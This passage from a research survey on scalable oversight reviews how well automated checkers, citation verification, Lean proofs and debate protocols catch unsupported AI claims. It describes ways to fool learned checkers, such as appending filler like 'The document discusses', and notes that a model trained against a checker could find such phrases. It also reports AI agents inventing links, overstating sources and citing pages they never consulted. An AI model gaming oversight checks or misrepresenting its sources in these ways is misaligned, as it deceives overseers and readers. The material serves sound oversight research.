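They then calculated how much AUROC an operator would lose because of this instability. The regret of a choice is the best AUROC that any of the eight scorers reached on a dataset minus the AUROC of the scorer the operator chose. Suppose the operator picks the scorer with the best average on three datasets and uses it on the fourth. If the fourth is LFQA, the operator picks the general inference model, and the regret is 0.378. If it is AttributedQA, the operator picks BERTScore, and the regret is 0.212. For the other two datasets, the operator picks MiniCheck, and the regret is 0.055 on Stanford-GenSearch and 0.041 on ExpertQA. The average regret is 0.172.

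Using MiniCheck everywhere would have lost only 0.044 on average. This figure benefits from hindsight, because identifying MiniCheck as the safest choice required results from all four datasets. MiniCheck is still a sensible default. On eight further datasets, it was the best scorer on four, while the general inference model's AUROC ranged from 0.494 to 0.946.

All eight scorers did poorly on ExpertQA, and the best reached only 0.618. Claude did better at 0.731, but it returned no usable score for 18 of the 120 items in its sample. This is discouraging because experts wrote the questions, so ExpertQA is the closest of the five datasets to the specialist work that scalable oversight is for. Scores have also barely improved since 2024, when GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 59.2%. The six leading systems in November 2026 scored between 59.0% and 60.6%. Ding and colleagues call the dataset underspecified,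 so problems with the labels may explain some of the low scores.

### Validation needs labels

Ding and colleagues recommend labelling a sample from the target domain and comparing several checkers on it before choosing one. A bank can do this by having its staff label a few hundred answers about its internal rules, but an overseer of unverifiable outputs can't, because nobody can supply the labels. The overseer could validate a checker on easier outputs and hope that it transfers to the hard ones. However, the audit found large transfer failures even between datasets with the same kind of question about the same kind of text.

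Labels from another model are a poor substitute for human labels. Ding and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items. The two models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect), but their kappa with the human labels was only about 0.47. An operator who took the models' agreement as a sign of accuracy would have greatly overestimated how accurate the labels were.

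Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, show that model-made labels can inflate a checker's measured accuracy. They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers from three language models, and had people label each sentence against the source. A judge prompted with three worked examples was right on 73.8% of the answers when scored against the human labels, and on 93.0% when scored against labels from a language model. The model's labels seem to have come from the same judge without the examples, so the 93.0% mostly measures the judge's agreement with itself.

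Planting errors is another easy way to get labels, since the experimenter knows where the errors are. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector on each of three datasets. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model wrote wrong answers on request, but only 0.671 on RAGTruth and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, where the errors occurred naturally. Planted errors may be so unlike natural ones that catching nearly all of them is little evidence that a detector will catch natural ones.

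Human labels also become less reliable as sources get longer. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, but an individual annotator was still right only about 77% of the time. They suspect that the long sources made the work hard. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the team collected up to six labels per sentence. Without similar care, an experimenter who audits a judge using labels hidden from it will count some annotator errors as the judge's mistakes.

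### Unsupported claims that good checkers accept

Every detector that Chen and colleagues tested scored below 0.7 F1 on naturally occurring errors. Their prompted judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer models may do better. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a wide range of detectors on four datasets of summaries, and none averaged above 78% balanced accuracy.

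The 2026 figures are only slightly better. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, report 79.5% for their system on the current 11-dataset LLM-AggreFact test. The best decision model has the same score. On the ten datasets that Tang and colleagues used, it averages about 78%, compared with GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024. A gain of about three points in two and a half years is small compared with the progress of language models on most other tasks.

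Balanced accuracy also hides large differences in the kinds of mistake that checkers make. GauntletScore combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model, and Hobbs and Hinson tested each part alone on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 32.2% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
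| Decision model B | 33.4% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model, prompted | 20.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 22.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |

An overseer who chose decision model A over the frontier model to save money would lose about one point of balanced accuracy, but the false-positive rate would rise from 20.5% to 32.2%. Even the strictest checker in the table accepts one unsupported claim in five.

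Tamber and colleagues improved on their earlier detectors with FaithJudge. The judge's prompt includes other summaries of the same article, along with human annotations of their errors. They tested it on FaithBench, a set of articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. The best ordinary detector had reached 68.8% balanced accuracy. Given annotations of nine other summaries, OpenAI's o3-mini reached 84.0%, though it still accepted 74 of the 396 summaries with clear errors.

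The method works well for ranking new models on articles that people have already annotated, which is how Tamber and colleagues use it. It can't help with a new article until someone has read the article and marked the errors in several summaries of it. An overseer with access to such a person could ask them to judge the output directly.

### Novels and research papers

Checking a claim against a whole book is harder, because the evidence may be anywhere in the book or spread throughout it. In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied this with five models' summaries of 26 novels. The novels were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. To avoid paying people to read whole books, Kim and colleagues hired annotators who had already read them for pleasure. The annotators judged 3,158 claims from 130 summaries, for a total of $5,200.

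Kim and colleagues then tested automatic raters on 723 claims with clear verdicts about seven of the shorter books. Of these claims, 69 were unfaithful. The best rater, Claude 3 Opus with the entire book in its prompt, reached an F1 of only 58.2 out of 100 on the unfaithful claims. The model did worse when given just the quotations that annotators had cited as evidence. A few accurate quotations may therefore not be enough for a judge, even if the source is all it lacks.

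Some of the errors explain why. One summary said that a character's mother confronts the person who sold her daughter's manuscript. This never happens, but no passage in the novel says so, and a checker can establish it only by considering every scene where the confrontation might have occurred. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required some kind of indirect reasoning. Other claims were about narrative structure or themes, and one annotator remarked that the right citation for some of these would be the whole book.

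More recent models still struggle with shorter sources when the errors are subtle. Song and colleagues collected 9,267 comments from peer reviews of 217 research papers and asked whether each comment misstated the paper. One reviewer complained that a method had been tested only on a model that wasn't publicly available, although the paper also reports results with a public model. GPT-5.5, with the whole paper in its prompt, reached an AUROC of 0.632 on language-processing papers, 0.669 on machine learning and 0.678 on natural science. The typical paper was about a tenth as long as one of the novels, but expert reviewers who were supposed to have read the papers had missed these errors in their own comments.

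On the language-processing papers, Jev was no better than guessing. Song and colleagues traced this to the way reviewers write, because a question such as "Did the authors test other models?" tacitly assumes that they didn't. The researchers had GPT-5.5 restate each comment as explicit premises without seeing the paper. Jev then checked the premises against the paper, and each comment received the score of its lowest-scoring premise. The combination reached 0.630 on these papers, almost matching GPT-5.5 alone at about half the cost.

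This seems to conflict with the finding that splitting claims doesn't help, but the texts were different. Tang and colleagues mostly split single sentences that already stated their facts, whereas the review comments left important assumptions unstated. Splitting also seems to help with longer summaries. One LLM-AggreFact dataset pairs full news articles with summaries of several sentences. On this dataset, MiniCheck scored 69.9% in 2024, the six leading systems of November 2026 scored between 63.9% and 67.8%, and GauntletScore scored 76.5%. GauntletScore correctly judged 15 claims that decision model A didn't, and eight of these depended on reading the summary one sentence at a time. However, the dataset has only 57 unsupported claims, and GauntletScore missed 24 of them.

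Checkers can lose accuracy well before a source is as long as a research paper. Chen and colleagues' prompted judge had an F1 of 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters and 0.621 on sources over 5,000 characters (roughly two pages). The F1 of their fine-tuned detector fell from 0.725 to 0.504.

### Raising a score without adding support

An unsupported claim can also pass because of words that have nothing to do with the source. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, found that word pairs such as "the document" and "document discusses" were unusually common in the summaries that several metrics scored highest. They then added the unfinished sentence "The document discusses" to the end of other summaries. This adds no information about the topic, but it and a similar filler sentence raised the scores of several metrics, including MiniCheck,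 by 0.1 to 0.15 on average. Human corrections of real errors raised scores by about as much.

In one example, adding the filler raised MiniCheck's score for the claim that water has a "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49, just below the usual threshold. In another, adding a statement that the summary agreed with the document raised the score for a claim about a games console's release date from 0.33 to 0.76 on a metric called AlignScore. Ramprasad and Wallace chose these examples because the changes were large, so most changes would be smaller. But the examples show that a learned checker can respond to features of its training data that have nothing to do with whether the source supports the claim. A person might find such a phrase by accident, and a model trained against the checker could find it by trial and error.

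When Ramprasad and Wallace appended a random sentence from the source to a summary that contained an error, scores on most of the metrics also rose, often by at least as much as when someone corrected the error. This resembles padding an answer with trivial claims, except that here the checker scored the whole summary at once.

GPT-4o-mini, the prompted model that Ramprasad and Wallace tested, was mostly unaffected by the filler, but its own knowledge sometimes misled it. They gave it Wikipedia articles altered to contain false facts, each with two summaries, one that matched the altered article and one that was true in reality but didn't match. The model should always have preferred the matching summary, but it preferred the other in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases.

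Larger models have the same weakness. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tested four large models on locating unsupported content in outputs, and the best reached an F1 of 0.67. The errors had two main causes. The models tended to overlook content that was true but missing from the source, because it agreed with what they had learned in training. They also flagged outputs for leaving out details, although the instructions covered only facts that the outputs included. FaithJudge also accepted 50 of the 84 FaithBench summaries whose additions were true but not in the article.

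A judge that relies on memory in this way partly measures correctness instead of faithfulness, and its memory may be out of date. If a company changed a rule last month, the judge is more likely to accept an answer that states the old rule.

### Exact checking in Lean

Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, checks entailment with fixed rules instead of a learned judgment. Axioms and definitions take the place of the passage, and a theorem takes the place of the claim. The author must also supply a proof. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by Lean's rules, and accepts or rejects the proof without using a score or threshold.

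If the kernel has no bugs, its false-positive rate is zero, because it cannot accept a theorem that doesn't follow from the axioms and definitions. This holds however capable or dishonest the author is, and no filler phrase will get a faulty proof through. The kernel is far simpler than an AI system that can find new proofs, but it can check proofs it could never have produced because the author has to break the argument into steps that need no mathematical insight to verify. Scalable oversight requires a weak overseer to check work in the same way, although few subjects allow it.

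The guarantee is one-sided, because Lean will reject a correct argument if the author leaves out a step, even one that any mathematician would accept. Authors can also mark a gap with "sorry", which tells Lean to treat the missing part as proved, or add a convenient assumption as a new axiom. Neither is hard to detect, since Lean can list every axiom a proof depends on.

A harder problem is checking whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 = 0. If the author overlooks these conventions, the theorem may be true for reasons unrelated to the original question. Contradictory assumptions are worse. Lean will accept a proof that every number both less than 3 and greater than 5 is prime, because no such number exists. That contradiction is easy to see, but in a research paper the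 conflicting conditions could be many definitions apart.

Having an expert compare the statement with the question, as Louadi calls for, can be demanding, but it is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. A proof can follow from definitions that don't describe what the mathematician had in mind, much as an output can be faithful to its source and still be incorrect.

About 45% of OpenAI's October manuscripts came with Lean code. Readers of those manuscripts can trust that the formal theorem follows and concentrate on what the theorem states. Lean's kernel catches mistakes like the sign error behind the three withdrawals, because a step with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before.

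Most RAG sources don't have a formal version. Before Lean could check a claim against a contract or a news article, someone would have to translate both into formal statements. A language model could do this, but whether its translation preserves the meaning of the text is another entailment problem, which Lean's kernel can't check.

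## Citation verification

The checks so far start from a supplied passage. When an AI system chooses and cites its own sources, an overseer must establish whether each source exists, contains the quoted words, and supports the claim, and whether the model relied on it. A citation can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Software can run the first two tests almost mechanically. Checkers often misjudge whether a source supports a claim, and nobody can tell from the answer alone whether the model relied on it.

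### Does the source exist?

To check a web citation, a program requests the address and sees whether a page loads. Dead links need a second step, because real pages also disappear. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) looks up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It classes the link as stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and as invented otherwise.

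They compared ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two were deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report with citations. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links were dead and 3.0% to 13.3% were invented. Google's deep research agent had the highest rates of both, and averaged 113 links per report. The two agents together invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight ordinary search models. But Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight search models.

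The mix of stale and invented links gives a clue to how a system works. A stale link suggests the system found a real page through an outdated search index. The archive held no copy of any dead link from four of the OpenAI search models, so these models may have been composing addresses instead of copying them from search results.

The ten systems are now more than a year old, and newer ones may invent fewer links. Rao and colleagues call their figures for invented links conservative lower bounds, but their method can overcount in at least one way, because it counts a link as invented if the real page vanished before the archive copied it.

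A claim with an invented link may still be true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written investment report that put the value of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys, another software company, at about $35 billion. The figure was right, but the press release cited for it didn't exist, and the Wayback Machine had no record of it.

Dead links are easy to detect automatically and easy to fix. Rao and colleagues wrote a link checker in 83 lines of code and let three models use it while answering 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, did worse and kept proposing addresses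 that the checker had already flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds.

Passing a link check proves only that a page exists at the address. Given feedback that a link is dead, a model can keep the sentence and replace the link with one to a live page on the same subject. The new link works, but the reader may have no more reason to believe the sentence than before.

### Do the quoted words appear in it?

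A program checks a quotation by comparing it with the source text character by character. A match proves that the source contains those words. The check is fully automatic if the program can get the text.

GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind, avoids misquotation altogether. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) explain that the model writes its claim, then the source's title, then a quotation between special markers. Within the quotation, the software allows only text copied exactly from a retrieved document. Without this constraint, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time after brief training.

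An exact quotation can be useless as evidence. Menick and colleagues asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to show that it was true. When they paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, only 3.5% passed. The software guaranteed that every quotation was exact, but an early version of the system, given a few examples but no special training, passed on 20.7% of questions that called for an explanation. Training on human ratings and choosing the best of 16 candidate answers raised this to 67%.

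A quotation can also mislead by leaving out context. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined snippets that two open-source deep research systems had copied from web pages. They asked a model whether the full page still supported each snippet. The model judged that it didn't for 3.8% of one system's snippets and 6.4% of the other's, usually a sign that the copying had cut off necessary context. It is less clear how often commercial systems invent quotations, since Rao and colleagues came across some but left counting them to a separate study.

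### Does the source support the claim?

This test checks whether the cited page supports the claim, usually with an entailment model or a prompted language model. If the checker is right and the page is accurate, a claim that passes is true. Software can run the whole test, but some verdicts will be wrong because the checker makes mistakes.

In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, researchers at JPMorganChase had four commercial deep research agents write reports on 25 large US companies. One report stated that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had accepted commitments from Amazon about its marketplace in February 2024 and closed its investigation. The cited page, the official one for the case, gives the closing date as 3 November. A reader who followed the link might easily have missed the error, because the regulator, company and outcome were all correct. Another report correctly gave Amazon's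 share count as about 10.6 billion but cited a page that didn't mention it.

The team split the reports into claims and had a language model compare each one with its cited page. These are the results for reports that followed the format of one professional research firm:

| Agent | Supported | Not supported | Could not be checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 86.0% | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| Perplexity | 75.6% | 18.5% | 5.9% |
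| Gemini | 69.6% | 17.3% | 13.1% |
| Grok | 53.2% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

When the reports followed a second firm's format, the support rates for OpenAI and Perplexity stayed above 80%, but Gemini's fell to 45.0% and Grok's to 40.6%. Gemini's fall came entirely from links that were too general, changed too often or wouldn't open, whose share rose to 43.3%. Its share of unsupported claims dropped to 11.7%. A support rate can therefore fall because the links are poor, even when the agent isn't making more things up.

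A deep research system usually consists of several models that pass notes to one another, and each can introduce errors. To trace where such errors start, Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's output with its input, which is much less text than all the original web pages. In AI-Q, a system from Nvidia, 70.8% of the sentences they sampled from the intermediate research notes contained a mistake. But 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator, the model that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported content. The rest were citation mistakes, such as dropping one of the sources a sentence needed. In those cases the system had the evidence but did not cite it correctly, so an overseer who treated every failed citation as a false claim would reject many supported claims. The automatic diagnosis matched human annotators on 76% of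 50 sentences, so these shares are approximate.

### Claims stronger than their sources

A claim can pass a support check and still overstate the evidence as a whole. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, call this smoothing. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several sources that has some support in them but is stronger or broader than they justify together.

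One report concluded that generating an image piece by piece, as a language model predicts words, looked more promising than diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion. One of the cited papers found that people preferred the images from its piece-by-piece model. But in a table in the same paper, that model scored lower than the competing diffusion model on an automatic benchmark, and other evidence in the cited papers showed that diffusion or mixed designs were competitive. A checker such as MiniCheck, which keeps only the highest score from any document, would miss all the evidence against the report's conclusion.

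Singha Roy and colleagues measure smoothing by first extracting a report's main conclusions. For each one, a language model searches every cited document for supporting evidence, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts it. The program groups the findings by topic, so that results on the same point can be weighed against each other. A final model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. Scores of 3 or more count as material smoothing, and scores of 4 or more as severe. The table shows the results on ResearcherBench, the largest of four sets of questions:

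| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open source) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open source) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

The percentages may be too high, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material smoothing. People also find these judgments hard, since two annotators gave the same score to 58% of 73 claims. The judge matched one of them on 56%. Gemini's lead is probably real. It cited more documents than most of the other systems, so there was more contrary evidence to find, but within any one system, citing more documents barely changed the score.

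Part of the explanation is that the agents hardly read their sources. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters, which are unlikely to include a paper's qualifications. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. Material smoothing fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either the documents or the instructions alone helped much less, so both seem to be necessary.

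### The measured rate depends on the checker

The percentage of citations found unsupported also depends heavily on who or what checks them. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave five checkers the same AI-written answers to scientific questions. The most lenient rated about 3% of the citations unsupported, and the strictest up to about 18%.

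They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a dataset with human labels:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 90% | 46% |
| OpenScholar's checker | 50% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 8% |
| RAGAS | 30% | 4% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 25% | 3% |

Goo and colleagues conclude that much of the rise from 3% to 18% comes from strict checkers rejecting good citations. The true share of unsupported citations remains unknown. It can't be worked out from the error rates in the table, because those evidently don't carry over from SciFact to the AI-written answers. AttrScore rejected 10% of supported claims on SciFact. At that rate, it would have flagged at least 10% of the citations in the AI-written answers even if all of them were sound, but it flagged only about 3% in the simplest setting.

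Goo and colleagues compared three citation checkers on 300 cited sentences and found that when one checker flagged a citation, another accepted it 60% to 80% of the time. An operator who replaced one checker with another would therefore send mostly different sentences to human reviewers.

### Guaranteeing that a check catches a chosen share

Goo and colleagues accept that the checker is imperfect and choose its cut-off so that it flags a stated share of the unsupported citations. The method, conformal calibration, has five steps:

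1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported.
2. Have the checker score each one, with higher scores meaning that support looks more likely, and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of unsupported citations that may slip through.
4. Calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number, and set the cut-off at the kth lowest score.
5. Flag every new citation that scores at or below the cut-off.

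Suppose there are 19 labelled citations and α is 0.1. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the cut-off is the 18th lowest score. If the system produces another unsupported citation from the same population as the labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of landing in the lowest 18 places and being flagged.

The proof holds for a checker of any quality. A poor checker still catches 90% of the unsupported citations but raises more false alarms. One that assigned scores at random would also flag about 90% of the good citations. Stricter guarantees require more labelled examples. A 99% guarantee requires at least 99, because with fewer, k is larger than n and the only safe rule is to flag everything.

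The guaranteed catch rate is an average over the sets of examples the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can give a lower rate. The guarantee alone is also not enough to work out what share of the citations that pass are unsupported, because that share also depends on how many unsupported citations the system produces.

The assumption that new errors resemble the labelled ones matters most in practice. Goo and colleagues calibrated the cut-off on QASA, a dataset of questions about research papers, where each unsupported example paired a claim with the wrong passage from the same paper. Cut-offs set to catch 90%, 94% or 98% of unsupported citations did so on further examples of this kind. The same cut-offs caught 37%, 44% and 61% of unsupported claims from SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim.

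Recalibrating on harder examples restores the guarantee but gives reviewers more citations to check. At the 90% setting, the rule flagged only about 3% of the citations from OpenScholar and 6% of those from PaperQA2, two systems that review scientific literature. Those figures come from calibrating on easy examples, so an operator can't expect both that workload and a 90% catch rate on realistic errors.

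The guarantee therefore needs gold labels from data similar to what the system will produce, and nobody can supply those for outputs that no human can judge. The guarantee would also stop applying if a model learned which unsupported claims score well, because its errors would no longer resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Did the model rely on the source?

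Goo and colleagues' tool also repairs citations. When a passage doesn't support a claim, the tool looks for another retrieved passage that does and moves the citation there. This helps a reader who wants evidence for the claim, but the new citation can't show where the model got the claim, because the tool chose the passage after the model wrote the claim.

Whether an answer relies on the source it cites matters when the source might change. Suppose a bank's assistant answers from memory and cites the current rule, which happens to match. The answer passes every other test, but if the bank then changes the rule, the assistant may go on giving the old answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of this failure in legal reasoning by language models, points out that the reverse also happens, when a model invents a citation although its verdict follows the real authority.

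A test of reliance compares the model's behaviour before and after someone changes its sources. If the answer or citation responds as expected, that is evidence that the source influenced the answer. A program can run the test, but it needs control over what the model reads and at least one extra run per answer, so someone who has only the finished report can't do it.

Wallat and colleagues based their test on the idea that adding an irrelevant document shouldn't change which source a model cites, as long as the answer stays the same. They used Command R+, which Cohere trained specifically to answer from documents. The model first answered questions from Wikipedia passages and cited its sources. The researchers then planted a short cited statement, typically two to four tokens (words or parts of words), at the end of a different passage, as Khan and Bhuyan later did in the Heath Ledger example.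 Wallat and colleagues then checked whether the model now cited that passage.

The result depended on which passage Wallat and colleagues altered. When the model repeated the original statement, it cited the planted words 12% of the time if they were in a randomly chosen passage, 55% if they were in a passage it had cited for something else, and 57% if they were in one it had judged relevant but hadn't cited. They summarize this as a lack of source reliance in up to 57% of citations.

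That summary is too strong. The 57% is the highest of three results from one model, and it measures how easily a few matching words lead the model to cite a passage. A model that had taken its answer from the original passage could still cite the planted copy on the second run. The test also assumes that the added words don't change how the model arrives at its answer, and Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't verify this. The experiment does show that Command R+ often chose citations by matching words, which makes its citations poor evidence of where its answers came from.

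Training models to give correct answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan ran a controlled version of the test on three search agents trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers, and compared each agent with the model it started from on four datasets. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, the change in post-rationalized citations was indistinguishable from zero, and in the other, they increased by 3.0 percentage points. Some of the margins of error are wide enough to allow an improvement of five points or more. However, the reward didn't depend on whether the cited passage had produced the answer, so there was little reason to expect an improvement.

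Other researchers remove sources one at a time. *ProvenAI* (2026) describes a system that was asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents that human annotators had marked as evidence. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the set of citations. This is a single example, and almost any change to a prompt can alter a model's output slightly.

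*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) handles that problem better because it compares each change with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The study removed single news articles from a forecasting model's prompts, 1,303 times in all. The size of the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the size of the change in the model's written reasoning (rank correlation 0.215), so the reasoning was a poor guide to which articles mattered. However, the study measured changes in the reasoning by overlap in wording, which is rough and could make the relationship look weaker than it is.

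Removal tests can also miss passages that the model used, because removing a passage doesn't always change the answer. If two passages both state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even if the model used both. Removing both may not change it either, because the model can answer from memory.

Checking an agent's log takes less work but is only a partial test, since an agent can't have relied on the body of a page it never opened. By this test, most of Luna's and Sonnet 5's citations may be based only on a search snippet. Logs can also reveal sources that an answer should have cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that some claims in answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek matched search results that the answers never cited. An overseer who checks only the listed citations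 would miss those pages.

### What citations cannot establish

Even a citation that passes all four tests may support a false claim. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported by the quotation, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Requiring a quotation makes this kind of mistake more likely, because the model has to quote something and there may be no web page stating that Red Bull doesn't give people wings.

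Restricting the system to trusted sites would help only a little. Menick and colleagues note that even Wikipedia contains errors and bias, and that no list of approved sources could cover every subject.

Quotations can also be accurate but unrepresentative. A model might cite a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it, or present one side of an ongoing controversy as settled. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for evidence against the claim. The smoothing study did something similar four years later, but its sceptical model searched only the documents that the report had cited, so a report that did not cite the failed replications could still score well.

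Some claims have no suitable quotation. To support the negative claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations. Menick and colleagues think such cases could be handled by a debate in which the judge accepts the claim if an opponent fails to find a counterexample. This works only if the opponent would probably find a counterexample if one existed. They consider statistical claims even harder, such as the claim that fewer than 30% of Wikipedia's articles about plants contain the word "foam". A program could count the articles, but the count would be a new finding that no source had reported.

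New findings are the most important case for scalable oversight because no source for them exists yet, and they already appear in ordinary research reports. One report in the smoothing study described three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run and concluded that using them together would keep even the largest models fast. The sources supported each technique separately, but none had tested the combination, so checking the three citations can't show whether the conclusion is true.

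The same problem affects the mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October. A checker can confirm that the earlier theorems they cite exist and that the manuscripts state them correctly. It can't find a source for the new theorem, because no earlier paper has proved it. A support check would therefore return "unsupported" whether the new theorem was true or false. Correct citations also wouldn't rule out the sign error behind the three withdrawals.

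An overseer can still determine whether the conclusion follows from the cited results, but only by checking the argument itself. In mathematics, Lean can do this for a proof that someone has translated into its language. In an experimental science, the overseer can treat the AI system's data and logs as the source and check the report against them. That would catch a misreported result, but not a faulty experiment that was reported accurately.

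## Experiments that hide the source from the judge

A quotation can be accurate and still mislead a reader who can't open the source. In oversight experiments built around this problem, two AI models read a story and argue about it, a program confirms which of their quotations are real, and a judge who hasn't read the story decides who is right. Debate helps these judges a great deal. It helps much less reliably when the judge can see everything but is less capable than the models, which is closer to the situation scalable oversight is meant for.

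### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of long texts. The team chose science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words), mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which the judges were unlikely to know. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. To have reliable labels for questions that can't be answered by skimming, they kept only those that all readers with unlimited time, but fewer than half of those given 45 seconds, had answered correctly.

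In a debate, two copies of the same model defended opposite answers for three rounds, in at most 150 words per turn. In consultancy, a single copy defended an assigned answer in up to 300 words per turn and took questions between rounds. Each question had one consultancy for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and the judge didn't know which one it was judging. The main experiments used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A model that hadn't seen the story then picked the most persuasive version.

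The models put their quotations between special tags. A program checked whether each quotation exactly matched text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marked it for the judge as verified or unverified. The models could still misquote, unlike in GopherCite, whose software made misquotation impossible.

In one story, the narrator suspects a man called Gorb of posing as an alien to get a job. One debater argued that the narrator didn't see Gorb as a hero, and quoted the line "I wasn't buying it, even if I could appreciate his cleverness intellectually." The program would also have verified just the first four words, which leave out the narrator's admiration.

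The table shows how often judges chose the right answer:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |

The 89% comes from the people who originally tested the dataset. Khan and colleagues treat it as a minimum because they used only questions that careful readers always got right.

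A useful summary is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

G = (accuracy with help − accuracy without help) / (accuracy with the story − accuracy without help)

For the model judge, G is 63% (28/44.5) for debate and 13% (6/44.5) for consultancy. Debate therefore recovered more than half of what the judge lost by not having the story.

The human results come from 21 paid judges, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Judges were right more often when they were confident. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, discarding verdicts with less than 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. An operator who can send doubtful cases elsewhere could use debate more safely than one would expect from the 88% accuracy.

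Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. Without labels, a developer can measure only whether the judge approves, so a method that makes judges less accurate as models learn to win approval is a poor choice.

### What the quotations contributed

To measure the value of quotations, Khan and colleagues ran both protocols with the judge seeing arguments alone, quotations alone, or both. GPT-4-Turbo argued and judged. Accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, because a model defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. It was highest with quotations alone, because adding arguments gave the wrong side more room to persuade. The team still used both in the main experiments, because people find quotations easier to follow with an explanation. The main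 results therefore understate how much quotations can help a model judge.

Human judges also relied on quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide.

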